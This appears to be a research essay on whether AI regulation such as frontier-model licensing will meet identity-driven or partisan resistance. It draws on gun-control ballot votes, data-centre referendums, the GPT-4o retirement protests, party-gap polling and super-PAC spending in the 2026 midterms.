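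Gun owners' commitment has given them influence beyond their numbers. Lacombe reports that they are much more likely than supporters of gun control to contact officials and to vote on this issue alone. In *Why Boycotting the NRA Will Never Work*, the psychologist William Swann (2018) writes that people whose personal identity has become "fused" with a group's are unwavering in their commitment, whereas a company such as Delta Air Lines weighs costs and benefits and may change its position when those change.

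### Climate taxes and Covid mandates

A fuel tax can threaten both a person's budget and his identity. A man who drives to work from a village pays more every week, and he may also feel that people in the city are judging how he lives. In France, a planned rise in fuel taxes set off mass protests in November 2018, and the government abandoned the increase within weeks. The protesters became known as the yellow vests because they wore the safety vests that French drivers have to carry. People who oppose climate taxes also tend to believe the taxes are unfair, so identity isn't the only explanation.

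A licence for frontier models would require nothing as personal as what Covid rules required of almost everyone. Governments told people to wear masks, and some governments and employers made vaccination a condition of work.

But opinion divided quickly over Covid, and the same could happen with AI. Hardly any American had a view on masks in 2019, but by the end of 2020 wearing or refusing one had become a sign of political loyalty in much of the country. Likewise, the yellow vests did not exist as a group before the fuel tax. People can form an identity in response to a rule, so the absence of one around AI today doesn't show that a future AI law would meet less of this kind of resistance.

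### What should follow if AI is different

The hypothesis is that AI rules meet less resistance because they bind a few firms, and most of the people they affect do not define themselves by AI. If it is right, we should see four things:

- Supporters of different parties give similar answers about AI rules.
- People change their minds when they hear an argument, even one that contradicts what they believed.
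- Few people outside the industry organise against the rules.
- Support is shallow, because people who favour the rules have no group identity to defend either.

Most polls fit the first prediction. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, for example, the party gap on formal review was 12 points. But this is a weak test, because polls also regularly find high support for gun background checks among Republicans and gun owners, according to The Trace (2022), a news site about guns. If party loyalty and identity affect people mainly during a campaign, a poll taken beforehand may not detect their effect.

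### Do people follow the arguments?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents first described in their own words how they thought automation and AI were affecting jobs. They were then randomly assigned to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement.

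The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third presented both views and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose which, if any, of three matching petitions they would sign.

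Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

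The statements mostly moved people away from their existing views. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about jobs. The pessimistic and balanced statements made people more likely to mention job losses, and most of that increase came from optimists.

This could partly be because someone who already worries about job losses can't easily start worrying about them. Still, if people reacted to AI as they do to guns, optimists should have dismissed the pessimistic politician or held their own views more firmly, and they did neither. Battiston and colleagues also found no significant differences between the political left and right, or between the three countries.

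Some groups did become more polarised after reading a statement. Among people over 65, people outside work, education and training, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI, support shifted away from the balanced petition and towards the optimistic and pessimistic ones. These results come from comparisons of many subgroups, so some may be due to chance. But people with exposed jobs are obvious candidates for developing an AI identity, because many people define themselves by their work.

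In an earlier, less reassuring experiment, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave some of their American and German respondents scientific information about automation's probable effect on jobs. The information reduced their worries, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. People with different expectations may therefore draw different conclusions from the same facts about AI, even if they don't see the issue as part of who they are.

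Easily changed opinions can also revert. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. In the meantime, the United States had elected a president and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have drawn respondents' attention elsewhere.

The experiment concerned jobs and automation, and participants did not judge frontier licences, compute caps or release restrictions. The politicians also had no party labels. A Republican who calmly considers an unnamed politician's speech might react quite differently if she knew Senator Sanders had given it.

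### Does anyone organise against AI rules?

Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they intended to sign a Change.org petition. Only about 3% of the sample signed one, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Some of the drop occurred because signing was inconvenient. The researchers had wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company made them put it at the end of the survey.

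The petition in favour of promoting AI got the fewest signatures, with 12% of the total, compared with 52% for the balanced petition and 36% for the pessimistic one. Only about 40 people out of 11,418 signed it. More AI enthusiasts might act to oppose a particular law than signed a general petition, but 40 is far fewer than the number of NRA members who have written to or called Congress.

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces engagement holds for only two of their three statements. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, while the pessimistic one, probably the closest to what a campaigner for stricter rules would say, had no clear effect in either direction. A campaign for AI licensing might therefore win agreement with its warnings without gaining many activists.

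Technology companies' money didn't win them many votes when American towns and cities decided on data centres in November 2026. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. It cites a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, for the claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Fox 2 Detroit, 2026) count the measures differently, and Fox 2 Detroit lists 44 successful restrictions. Both report only one industry win, which Fox 2 Detroit places in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

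These places were not typical. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. The voters' reasons were also mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. The results suggest that the industry lacks a large base of loyal supporters, but they don't show how people would vote on a licence for frontier models.

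### Is support for the rules shallow?

Data centres don't fit this prediction. Mother Jones reports on a national poll, published the day after the election, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. People often exaggerate an issue's influence when a pollster asks about it by name, and this question combined AI with data centres. But candidates evidently thought the subject could win votes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and he won the Senate seat.

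One of Battiston and colleagues' arguments is also out of date. They set out to explain why politicians avoided AI, which was a fair description in 2024, but by the end of 2026 politicians were campaigning on data centres. No one appears to have measured how many people would change their vote over licensing, so support for it may well be as shallow as the hypothesis predicts.

### What happened to background checks at the ballot box

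US federal law requires background checks for gun purchases from licensed dealers but not for sales between private individuals. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on whether to extend the checks to most private sales. Fortune's *4 Gun Control Measures Are Expected to Pass on Tuesday* (2016), a Reuters report from election day, reported that polls suggested all four of that year's state gun measures would pass.

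Maine voters rejected their background-check measure by 51.8% to 48.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. Nevada's passed with 50.45%, a margin of 9,899 votes out of 1.1 million, according to vote totals in Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*. Supporters in Nevada had raised $19.8 million and opponents $6.7 million, so a lack of money can't explain the narrow margin.

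The Trace reports that Nate Cohn of the New York Times compared these two votes, and two similar ones in Washington and California, with national surveys. Support was 22 to 36 points lower than the surveys had implied. A column in The Hill objects that the measures still passed in three of the four states. That matters to people who want the law, but the surveys were a poor forecast of the vote.

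#### Why the majorities shrank

Identity is only part of the explanation. Jonathan Robinson and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw matched about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of public opinion on the same issue in each state (interview in Grossmann, 2022, *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*). In Nevada, an estimated 86% of people favoured background checks.

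Polls and votes were clearly related, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. But large majorities in polls shrank in the votes, whichever side they favoured. Conservative proposals to require a parent's consent before a minor's abortion and proposals to raise the minimum wage both did worse in votes than in surveys.

With a correlation of that size, popular proposals will probably do less well in votes than in polls, relative to the average proposal. If the correlation is 0.65, a measure whose poll support is 2 standard deviations above average should typically get a vote only 1.3 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.65). This gap tends to be largest for the most popular proposals. AI rules are among the more popular proposals in American polls, so their votes may well fall short in this way.

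Robinson thinks much of the cause is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* (2023) describes how he and his colleagues tested this in May 2022 with about 6,000 people and four policies, including background checks. One version of the question used ordinary survey wording, another emphasised that the proposal would change the law, and a third copied the language of a ballot measure. Data for Progress' *What Can Ballot Initiatives Defending Abortion Rights Tell Us About Public Opinion* reports that the second and third versions lowered support for parental-consent laws by 6 to 7 points on average. Robinson says the change came mostly from people who had been unsure or only weakly in favour.

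A fall of 6 or 7 points is far smaller than Nevada's gap of about 36. Part of the remaining gap probably appeared before election day, since Ballotpedia puts support in polls on the Nevada measure at around 61%. The drop from the 86% estimate to 61% suggests that many people liked background checks in general but had doubts about this proposal, or had heard the case against it. Support then fell by about 11 more points between those polls and the vote.

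Some people may also have misunderstood the existing law. Ballotpedia cites a Yale survey from January 2016 in which 77% of Americans favoured universal background checks but only 53% wanted stricter gun laws. In the same survey, 41% thought federal law already required a check for every purchase. Those respondents could sincerely support the checks and still see no need for a new law.

Party and local culture also mattered. Background checks had broad support in surveys, but Maine's vote on them closely followed the 2016 presidential vote. Ballotpedia's figures for the state's 16 counties show a correlation of −0.94 between Donald Trump's margin and the share who voted for background checks. The yes vote was 64% in Cumberland County, which Trump lost by 26 points, and 27% in Piscataquis County, which he won by 25 points. Rural counties probably have both more Trump voters and more gun owners,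 so these results can't separate party loyalty from attachment to guns.

### Could AI licensing meet the same gap?

A similar gap between polls and votes could probably appear for AI rules, though it might well be smaller. Status quo bias doesn't depend on identity, so it should affect an AI licence too. The joint poll on SB 1047 gives some idea of what a campaign might do. Voters initially supported the bill by 62% to 25%, but by only 48% to 33% after hearing the fullest arguments. If everyone still undecided had voted no, the bill would have lost by 52% to 48%, the same result as in Maine. If they had stayed at home, it would have won with 59%.

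A large majority in a poll can hold up in a vote, as opposition to data centres did. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey by Heatmap in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities, close to the 77% who voted against them in November. The match is partly luck, because the two figures cover different groups of people, but there was no sign of a collapse like the one in Nevada.

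Status quo bias may explain the difference between the votes. Banning data centres keeps a town much as it was, so the bias helps the ban. Background checks change how people buy guns, so the same bias hurts them. It could help or hurt AI licensing, depending on how people describe it. Opponents could call it a new bureaucracy, while supporters could say it stops companies from changing everyone's life without permission. Robinson's experiments suggest the first description would reduce support for licensing somewhat, but nobody appears to have tested the second.

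The data-centre campaigns also produced some evidence on support for a policy close to a compute cap. Fox 2 Detroit reports an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 57% of adults in Ohio supported legal restrictions and "megawatt caps" on very large data centres. Limiting a data centre's electricity indirectly limits its computing power. As elsewhere, though, the main concerns were household bills and the power grid.

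A national AI licence would need an act of Congress rather than a referendum, and gun policy shows that a popular idea can fail there. In 2013 a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end debate. The criminologist John Roman, quoted in The Trace, warns that people can all share an opinion without feeling strongly about it. In a May 2022 Monmouth University poll, gun control ranked fifth of six issues in importance to people's votes.

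Winning a vote doesn't always mean a law can be enforced. Nevada's measure required the FBI to run the new background checks, but the FBI refused, and the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable. The legislature passed a replacement in 2019, which took effect in January 2020, more than three years after the vote. A hastily written AI law could have the same problem if it assigned testing to an agency that lacked the staff or the will to do it.

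### People for whom AI is personal

Some people are strongly attached to AI, as OpenAI discovered when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o as the default for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw developers' access to GPT-4o in February.

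Some users grieved for GPT-4o, which a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described as "like a friend of my heart". But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in only 402 of the 1,482 posts it coded, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and learned its quirks, and paying customers complained that OpenAI had violated their right to choose their own tools. Gun owners' objections to regulation similarly combine affection for guns with a principle about freedom.

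The protesters also began to act as a group. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme and put 6,262 of them, or 11% of those the researchers could classify, under collective action. That count doesn't show how many people took part, because one person can post hundreds of times. The protesters got OpenAI to delay the model's retirement but couldn't prevent it.

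They were angry at a company's decision, not a law. A government that ordered a popular model off the market could expect the same anger, and suspicion that officials were interfering in private relationships. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the models were so new that few users could have become attached to them. Requiring a licence before release largely avoids the problem, because nobody has had time to become attached to the model. A compute cap does the same for models that nobody has trained yet. The risk is greatest with a rule that lets regulators withdraw a model after people have spent a year talking to it.

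Artists' identity is more likely to increase their support for restrictions. An illustrator may feel that a model trained on her drawings has taken something personal, and she has colleagues in her profession to organise with. Supporters of gun control have mostly lacked such a shared identity, as the newspaper letters Lacombe studied show. But artists who want payment, or a say in whether companies train on their work, would get neither from a licence aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they might not campaign hard for one.

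*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a registered experiment designed to test more directly whether identity affects opinions about AI. Some participants reflect on their economic group, such as their class or occupation, and others on their cultural group. All then divide $100 between four organisations and answer questions about AI policies, which include job retraining and national security but not licensing. Wang planned to finish in November 2026 with 600 to 800 people, enough to detect only fairly large differences between the effects of the two kinds of identity.

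Developers who build on open-weight models are the closest equivalent to gun owners, although no major study appears to have measured how strongly they identify with the cause of open release. Many programmers see sharing code as a moral principle, and they meet at conferences and work on projects together, much as gun owners meet at ranges. A ban on publishing weights would take away something they use and treat a practice they are proud of as dangerous.

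The people likely to resist limits on open weights are a far smaller group than gun owners, who make up roughly a third of American adults. They also have no equivalent of the NRA, which spent decades building and maintaining its members' identity (Lacombe, *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, 2021). But a small, committed group can still defeat a less committed majority, as the opponents of SB 1047 did in 2024. A government that wants to restrict open weights could reduce this risk by setting its threshold high enough to exempt hobbyists and university laboratories. The limits in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues are too low to exempt them.

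## Is support for AI rules dividing by party?

Most Democrats and most Republicans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated. Support is usually somewhat higher among Democrats, but there is no good evidence that the gap is growing. Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI has changed much more. Since 2024, Democrats have lost confidence in it and Republicans have gained some. Democrats and Republicans have also begun to differ in their opinions of AI companies. Nearly all of this evidence is about AI regulation in general, not licensing, compute caps or release restrictions.

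### Party gaps since 2025

In April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The University of Massachusetts researchers concluded that the parties were "of one mind", which understates a 12-point gap. They also found that party made no significant difference after they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party divide.

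Less than a year later, a poll by another university found slightly more support for regulating AI among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour, in a survey of 1,032 adults on 20–23 February 2026. The margin of error on that gap is probably 8 or 9 points, so support may have been equal in the two parties.

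In the same weeks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point gap in the other direction, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. A likely explanation is that Annenberg asked people to judge a government led by a Republican president, which gave Democrats a reason to be critical whatever they thought about AI. The results differ too much for chance to be a plausible explanation.

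Polls from the autumn of 2026 vary in the same way. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found a gap of only 7 points on whether safety or innovation mattered more. The October AP-NORC poll found a gap of about 25 points on whether AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That month the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more to regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves, and the gap was 21 points.

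| Date | Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| February 2026 | Vanderbilt, reported by Axios | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Formal review of the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | +12 |
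| September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About +25 |
| October 2026 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia only | Government should do more, not leave it to companies | 82% | 61% | +21 |

The three party gaps above 20 points all come from questions about the present: whether the government has done too little, whether it should do more, and whether AI is moving too fast. When pollsters asked what people wanted or valued in general, the gap never exceeded 12 points. The type of question explains the table better than time does, because the gap was already 24 points in early 2026.

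Each row of the table uses a different question, so the rows can't establish a trend. YouGov found that fear of AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives, which suggests that concern about AI may be dividing politically. Fear and support for rules are only weakly linked, so this finding doesn't show that support is dividing too.

### Who trusts the government to regulate AI?

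The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and again in February 2026 how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
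|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Government | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it, a swing of 29 points. The swing in doubt about companies was 13 points.

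The obvious cause is that Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. But Democrats moved about twice as far as Republicans, so there may be other causes. Democrats may also have disliked Trump's deregulation of AI, while some Republicans distrust federal agencies whoever is president. The reversal had probably happened by 2025, when a differently worded Pew survey found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

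Democrats lost confidence in the government but still wanted it to act. If the Pew and Annenberg figures are both right, at least 51% of Democrats (74 + 77 − 100) both doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively and thought it had done too little.

Distrust of the regulator could still affect whether people accept its licensing decisions. A Democrat who supports licensing might suspect favouritism if officials appointed by Trump refused to license a model from a company he had quarrelled with. Under a Democratic president, a Republican might suspect the same agency of favouritism. Trust in the regulator could therefore reverse whenever the other party wins the presidency, even if support for the law stayed the same.

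### Opinions of AI companies

The Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known brands, also shows a widening gap between the parties. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also did better among Republicans.

Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because the company would not let them be used in fully autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. The quarrel may have helped Anthropic with Democrats or hurt it with Republicans, but the company was new to the ranking, so there is no earlier score to compare. If the quarrel mattered, people may be judging AI companies partly by how friendly they seem with the president.

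The Washington Times exaggerates when it says Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who distrusted AI companies were more likely to support slowing AI down. If Democrats keep losing trust in these companies, the partisan gap on AI rules could eventually widen, with Democrats wanting stricter limits than Republicans do.

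### How AI compares with other issues

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Donald Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The share who thought the two would have done about the same was also largest on AI regulation, at 22% in each party.

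AI divides Americans less than most issues do, but 65 points is still a very large gap. It is nearly three times the gap in the same survey on whether the government had done too little. The first question is about politicians and the second is about policy, but the contrast gives some idea of how far opinion might split if voters came to see an AI licence as one party's project.

### Four triggers of polarisation

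AI was once an issue on which neither party had a settled position. To find out how such issues become partisan, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied four AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed state legislators. They identify four possible triggers:

- how politicians define the problem
- which policy tool they choose, such as a disclosure rule or a ban
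- who takes part in the debate
- which established policy area the issue becomes attached to, with its existing lobbies, experts and party loyalties.

Idaho's legislature avoided a partisan fight over a 2019 bill by shifting its focus from racial bias to secrecy. The bill covered software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that this was a real problem. The Republican sponsor then argued that "we need to see inside the black box", and legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI remained focused on racial discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

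In Illinois, party support for AI hiring rules depended on the policy tool. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report applicants' race if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

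Colorado's two bills also drew different participants. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the insurance bill, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics appeared. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill won more Republican votes than the insurance bill, although it was fairly strict. It covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it as an ordinary crime bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of deliberate choice of policy area "subsystem shopping".

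Business interests can also lead Republicans to support regulation. The trade association for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft Idaho's bill because software that got more defendants released without bail threatened its members' income.

The legislators' answers fit these cases. Of those surveyed, 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for increasing the government's expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans.

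Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, about 2%. They included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if the sample were random, the margin of error on a party gap would be about 18 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is probably real. But the parties could still differ by a fairly large amount on questions where Jacobson and colleagues report no significant difference, such as whether to start regulating now.

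#### What the triggers imply for frontier models

A licence for frontier models would probably divide legislators more than a disclosure rule would, because it is a strong policy tool and would need a government agency with technical staff. But losing control of an AI system is a new problem that the parties have not spent decades fighting over, which should reduce the division. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats support the rules as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid anything stronger.

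Voters seem less troubled by strong AI regulation than legislators are. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, more than 80% of respondents in each party favoured a compulsory test for AI systems, though the proposed test was not for frontier models.

Data centres are a good example of the fourth trigger. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more of them for AI. This 32-point gap is 11 points wider than the gap on regulation. Opponents' main concerns included the environment, an issue the parties had argued about long before AI. AP-NORC found that Democrats gave higher priority to limiting AI's environmental harm, while Republicans gave higher priority to economic growth and competition with countries like China. A compute cap presented as a way to save water and electricity might therefore appeal to Democrats and lose Republicans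 who would have supported it on safety grounds.

### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

In September 2026 Trump publicly rejected guardrails on AI. This gave his supporters a partisan cue, or information about where a party or leader stands on a policy. The best way to test a cue's effect is an experiment that names the leader to only some respondents.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. The survey showed voters statements by well-known people without the speakers' names. Forty-four per cent agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works "against the working man", while 35% agreed with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that the country should remove red tape to help its companies win. No second group saw the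 names, so the survey doesn't measure how much the speaker's identity mattered. It does suggest that a Republican case against AI can be at least as persuasive as the White House's case for it when voters judge the words alone.

The evidence on whether Republicans follow Trump's own cue is less direct. When *Trump and AI* polled likely voters on 15–16 September, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% innovation. Asked about Trump's priority, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) therefore put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first. The rest may not have known his position, in which case they could not have followed it.

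In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of the way Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. More were unsure about the policy (42%) than disapproved of it (18%). Among Republicans with an opinion, 69% approved.

Several things may have weakened the cue:

- Republican leaders had disagreed in public. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, and the Senate removed it from Trump's tax and spending bill by 99 votes to 1.
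- Trump's own message was mixed. Later in September he signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with six companies, so a loyal Republican could believe that he favoured some safeguards.
- His standing with Republicans was falling. Strength In Numbers/Verasight found that his net approval among Republicans and people who lean Republican dropped from +54 in August to +43 in September.

Republican support for regulation did not collapse after Trump's comments. In October, 61% of Republicans in the Georgia poll wanted the government to do more, and about half of Republicans nationally told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But neither result can be compared with an identical question asked before the comments, so support could have fallen by several points undetected.

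Trump's argument about China may persuade people more than his name does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll in which many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, prioritised keeping a lead over other countries. But these voters may have held that view long before he used it against AI rules.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, but not mainly because of AI. CBS News (2026) reports from its exit polls that economic issues dragged Republicans down. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) adds that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their community but still predominantly voted Republican.

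Money from AI interests did not divide neatly by party either. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which shares a name with the polling firm, wants stronger safeguards and gets significant funding from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

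NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record doesn't mean that voters preferred its policies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

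The networks' biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

Some Republicans didn't fit a party divide either. Public First backed Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. After that spending, he endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

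The industry's clearest defeat came in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats were also doing well across the country, so one race can't show how many votes the nickname gained Andrews.

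Politicians and donors show some signs of dividing faster than voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Representative Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to pause AI development, said after the election that House Democrats must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

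It is less clear that voters already see AI as a Democratic issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, reports a significant advantage for the party on AI. About two weeks later, AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

A licensing law would probably need Republican help whichever party voters prefer. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto a bill. Most supporters of Republican senators want more regulation, but the midterms gave the senators little reason to fear losing them by voting against it.

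## Will people accept restrictions that cost them something?

Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules, and warnings about China don't seem to change many minds. But "slower" is vague, and it is no sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. Far fewer people favour a tax on using AI, which they might have to pay themselves. Some unpopular rules, such as Stockholm's congestion charge, gained support once people had lived with them. That would probably be less likely with a compute cap, because people couldn't see any disasters it prevented.

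### Who would bear the costs?

The table lists the likely burdens of each measure and who would bear them. These are predictions based on how the rules would work.

| Cost | Licensing | Compute cap | Release restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed medical advances | Patients wait while officials review a model | Patients wait as long as the cap lasts, if progress needs bigger models | Patients wait if medical researchers lose access too |
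| Dearer or weaker products | Users pay part of the cost of testing | Users get models that improve more slowly | Users get an older model, or one with fewer features |
| Lost access | Users wait for new models but keep old ones | Users wait for models that may never come | Users can lose a model they already rely on |
| Fewer new firms | Startups that want to train frontier models | Any developer above the limit, including universities if it is low | Open-weight developers and firms that build on their models |
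| Ground lost to China | Probably small if reviews are quick | Large unless China accepts the same cap | Small if the government and approved firms keep access |

The length of a delay matters a great deal. Suppose a new model would help researchers find a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year. Delaying the drug by 60 days for a review would lead to about 160 deaths, while delaying it by five years under a cap would lead to 5,000. A person could reasonably accept the first delay and reject the second, especially if she thought either rule would save lives in other ways. Pollsters who ask about "slower" development don't distinguish between these delays.

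Sceptics of regulation rely heavily on AI's medical benefits. The AI Policy Institute summarises their argument in its June 2026 report, which is that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to medical and legal expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains. Some critics of a pause go further and argue that delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of people alive today. Supporters of regulation reply that the abilities that help a model find drugs also make biological weapons easier to build.

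People seem to take both the benefits and the risks of AI seriously. CBS News found in September 2026 that people expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. This was one reason very few wanted to stop it completely, though they did want to slow it down. The Future of Life Institute found that majorities considered the benefits of advanced AI good reasons to develop it and the risks good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to see the risks that way.

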